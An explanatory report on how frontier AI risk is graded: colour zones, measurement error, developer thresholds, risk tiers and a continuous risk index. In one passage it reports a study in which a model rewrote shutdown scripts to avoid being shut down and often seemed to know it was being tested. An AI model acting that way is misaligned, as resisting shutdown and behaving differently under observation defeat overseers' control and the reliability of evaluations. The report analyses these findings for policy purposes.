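*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from late 2026, is much closer to a graded scale. It says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous. The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal draws on the Department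 of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, both of which attach specific safeguards to each level. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the risk.

The proposal would provide much of what the American terrorism scale lacked, because each level would come with precise duties and someone to enforce them. It would also take the choice of thresholds away from developers, who make that choice under the Framework. It would work equally well with numbers or letters instead of colours.

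All of this is good evidence that people want shared thresholds, and in some cases shared levels. But there is no documented case of an official approving, delaying or restricting a model because of its colour, so the claim that the zones help governments decide still rests on argument alone.

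## What does a colour hide?

No one appears to have published a critique of the Framework's zones, but researchers who study AI thresholds and risk ratings more generally have raised four objections that also apply to the zones. Test results are inexact, one colour can cover very different models, a model's behaviour depends on how people run it, and somebody has to choose where to draw the lines between zones.

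### Inexact scores

A colour can hide how likely a model is to belong in a higher zone. Suppose testers score dangerous capability from 0 to 100, and a model turns yellow at 50. Two models score 48 and 40, so both are green. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and the testers know nothing else about the models, there is about a 34% chance that the first model's true level is above 50, and about a 2% chance that the second's is.

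The more colours a model has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If each of seven colours has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In practice the errors are probably linked, because testers who fail to draw out a model's full ability in one area are likely to fail in others too. This makes it more likely that all seven colours are right, but also that several are wrong at once.

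Real tests can be much less precise than this example. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in a later one, so a line at 50% would have put the two results in different zones. By the same statistical method, a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

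The errors also tend to make models look less capable than they are. On the same simulated attack, models did up to 59% better when testers let them process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A tester with a small budget will therefore underestimate a model. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, describes capability evaluations as lower bounds on what a model can do. The true chance that the model in the example belongs in the yellow zone may well be higher than 34%.

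An assessor could deal with much of this by publishing a confidence rating with each colour, or using an "undetermined" label when the range of plausible scores includes the line. The laboratory's biology results of July 2025 needed such a label. Readers might trust an assessor less for admitting doubt, but the effect was small in five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. "48, probably between 38 and 58" should therefore reduce trust less than "48, though this is uncertain". The experiments tested the public's reaction to facts and figures in the news, not officials' reactions to AI ratings.

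Caputo and colleagues suggest a different remedy, a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier. The buffer would be wider where measurements are worse and where the risk is more severe. In the example, keeping the chance of a falsely green model to 5% would mean lowering the cut-off from 50 to about 42. This would cause more false alarms, because a model whose true level is 45 would then come out yellow about three times in four. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, which a buffer can't do.

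Some developers already apply safeguards when they are unsure whether a model needs them. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, but it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. An "undetermined" label would also need to require safeguards by default, or developers could use it to avoid the duties that come with yellow.

### Different risks, same colour

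If the yellow zone runs from 50 to 90, a model that scores 51 has the same colour as one that scores 89, but a different colour from one that scores 49. Something similar has happened on CyBench, where the yellow line is a 40% success rate. The best model in the 2025 report scored 25%, Concordia AI had recorded a top score of 40% by autumn 2025, and Anterola and colleagues put it at about 93% in 2026. The red line has no number on this test, so models at 41% and 93% are both above the only numerical line.

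Colours can also put risks in the wrong order. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed this for risk matrices, which plot likelihood against impact. A simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% and impact at $50 million. Risks low on both are green, those high on both are red, and the rest are yellow.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
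| A | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Green |
| B | 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Yellow |
| C | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Yellow |

The green risk has more than twice the expected loss of either yellow one, so an official who spent money on the yellow risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox found that this can happen when more likely risks tend to have smaller impacts, as they do here. This is common because minor incidents usually outnumber disasters.

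On any single test, a more dangerous score never gets a safer colour. Although the zones are not a matrix, Cox's problem still appears when someone compares colours across areas. A model that is yellow for persuasion and green for cyber offense does not necessarily pose a greater risk through persuasion, because the thresholds come from different tests and nobody has put them on a common scale of harm.

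Replacing colours with words would not help. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers could tell from the new label that the risk had gone up, but not by how much.

One argument for the zones is that any rule that triggers a duty has to discard information. A developer either restricts a release or doesn't, so there has to be a cut-off, and some similar models will fall on opposite sides of it. Publishing the score next to the colour restores most of the lost detail. The 2025 report published its scores and the six-step scale behind the three colours.

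Drawing lines where something changes in kind also helps. Anterola and colleagues propose several thresholds for cyber risk, starting with a model's first full completion of the 32-step attack. No model released before 2026 had achieved this. They argue that a change from never to sometimes is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%. To avoid relying on one noisy attempt, they also require the statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because even one success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.3%. But a single completion still proves that a model can carry out the whole attack.

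### One model, several configurations

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much a model's rating can depend on its guardrails, the extra protections that an operator puts around it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, commissioned the study of its open-weight model but had no say in the tests or findings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. If yellow began at 25%, the model would be yellow without guardrails and green with them.

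When attackers kept adapting their attempts to get past the safeguards, the model's safety score fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks.

The shutdown figures need some caution because Concordia AI found that, on this benchmark, the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Such a model might behave better than it would in real use, or it might play the role the scenario seems to call for, so the figures could be too high or too low.

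The configuration a colour should describe depends on the decision. For a decision on whether to publish the weights, the colour should describe the model without guardrails and under attack, since anyone who downloads it can run it that way. A ministry buying access to a guarded online service needs to know how that service behaves, and a single colour cannot describe both configurations.

Scores that combine capability with safeguards, such as Shanghai AI Lab's average of error and refusal rates for biological knowledge, can also hide how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. A model that gets 10% of the answers wrong on both knowledge tests and refuses every dangerous request scores 55%. So does a model that gets 60% wrong and refuses half the requests. Both get the same colour on release. If someone removes the refusals, the first model is far more dangerous, and its score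 falls to 5% while the second's falls to 30%.

Giving each configuration its own colour would mean 28 colours for seven risk areas and four configurations, too many for a minister to take in at a glance. Rating two configurations might be enough for most decisions: the model as the developer offers it, and the most dangerous version that an outsider could realistically produce. Either rating could go out of date. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing models after release, because someone may find a new way to bypass the safeguards or get more capability out of an old model.

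### Who draws the lines

Governments have mostly left this choice to developers. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

The resulting thresholds differ a great deal, as Anterola and colleagues found when they compared three American developers' wording. For cyber risk, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic left its cyber threshold undecided, then dropped the category in February 2026.

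Two models released that April were treated differently as a result. GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, met OpenAI's threshold, and the company added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts but triggered nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy, because the policy no longer had a cyber threshold.

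A developer that writes a threshold also interprets it. Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that "significantly help" capable groups cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. In the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that, at face value, "many models already" give significant help of this kind. It considered this reading too literal, said that the model did not pass the threshold, and signalled that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but an outsider could not have predicted its conclusion from the published threshold.

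The laboratory's yellow lines are public and mostly numerical, so they are easier to check than phrases like "significantly help", though its red lines still depend on judgement.

Deciding how much risk a society should accept requires judgement, because no experiment can determine it. Caputo and colleagues think governments and public deliberation should decide, because companies face competitive pressure to cut corners. They also think drawing lines is useful in itself, since defining what is "unacceptable" forces people to say how much risk they will tolerate. Making the lines public, even while they are provisional, also makes them easier to challenge than decisions made in private.

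Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it. Any company could set a stricter threshold for itself. Outside testers could check parts of this now, but no institution can enforce it across companies. California's SB-53, for instance, penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for falling short of a shared standard.

### What the alternatives would tell a policymaker

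Three other approaches are already in use or under development. Each of them would give policymakers something that the colours leave out.

| Approach | What a policymaker learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Green, yellow and red zones | Which rule the developer should follow | How close the model is to the next line, and how certain the result is |
| Capability thresholds with required safeguards | What the model can do and which protections it needs | How likely harm is, and how severe |
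| Quantitative risk tiers | How much harm to expect from a particular kind of release | How far the estimate depends on assumptions |
| Continuous risk index | Which models score worst and how the trend is moving | What anyone should do at a given score |

**Capability thresholds**, the usual choice of frontier developers, describe a concrete ability, so a policymaker can picture what has changed. For example, OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra found that, with suitable tools and access, the model could discover unknown software flaws without step-by-step human guidance and work out how to exploit them in well-protected systems. The company responded by isolating the model more strictly and monitoring everything it did during a task, according to Xinhua's *综述丨前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026). An official would have learned much less from "yellow for cyber offense". The zones are a version of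 this approach that replaces the description of the ability with a colour.

**Quantitative risk tiers** sort models by expected harm. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues use this formula:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $45 million, so the model is responsible for an extra $25 million. The researchers then multiply this extra harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for general access through an online service, less than 1 for restricted access and potentially more than 1 for open weights. This accounts for a model's configuration better than a single colour does,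 because each kind of release gets its own estimate.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that general access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To bring this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under general access. But these figures are based on weak inputs. The calculation starts from the world's current losses from cybercrime, which could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own estimates. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI defences prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the added harm would fall to about $31 billion a year.

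The researchers rely only on the broad conclusion that general access would add more than $1 billion a year, which holds across the range of starting points. They found the evidence on biology too limited to set a number. Caputo and colleagues would use representative scenarios for risks like these, where the margins of error are too wide for a useful estimate.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform uses **a continuous risk index**. It runs benchmarks in each risk area, gives every model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them into an index that rises with capability and falls with safety. In the year to autumn 2025, the highest index recorded rose by 31% for cyber offense, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. A table of colours could easily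 have missed these increases, because a risk can rise by half without crossing the threshold between two colours.

The index also shows differences between areas over time. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. But because the index combines capability with safety, a highly capable model with strong safeguards can score as well as a weak model with few. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in 2025, but policymakers can infer little from this about how dangerous those models would be if someone stole their weights and removed the safeguards.

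Version 2.0 of the platform, launched in July 2026, added harmful manipulation as a fifth area and covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). The severalfold rise reported that August is hard to compare with the 2025 percentages because the new version may use a different scale. Although the index is continuous, Concordia AI still drew a "key threshold" to show readers which changes mattered most.
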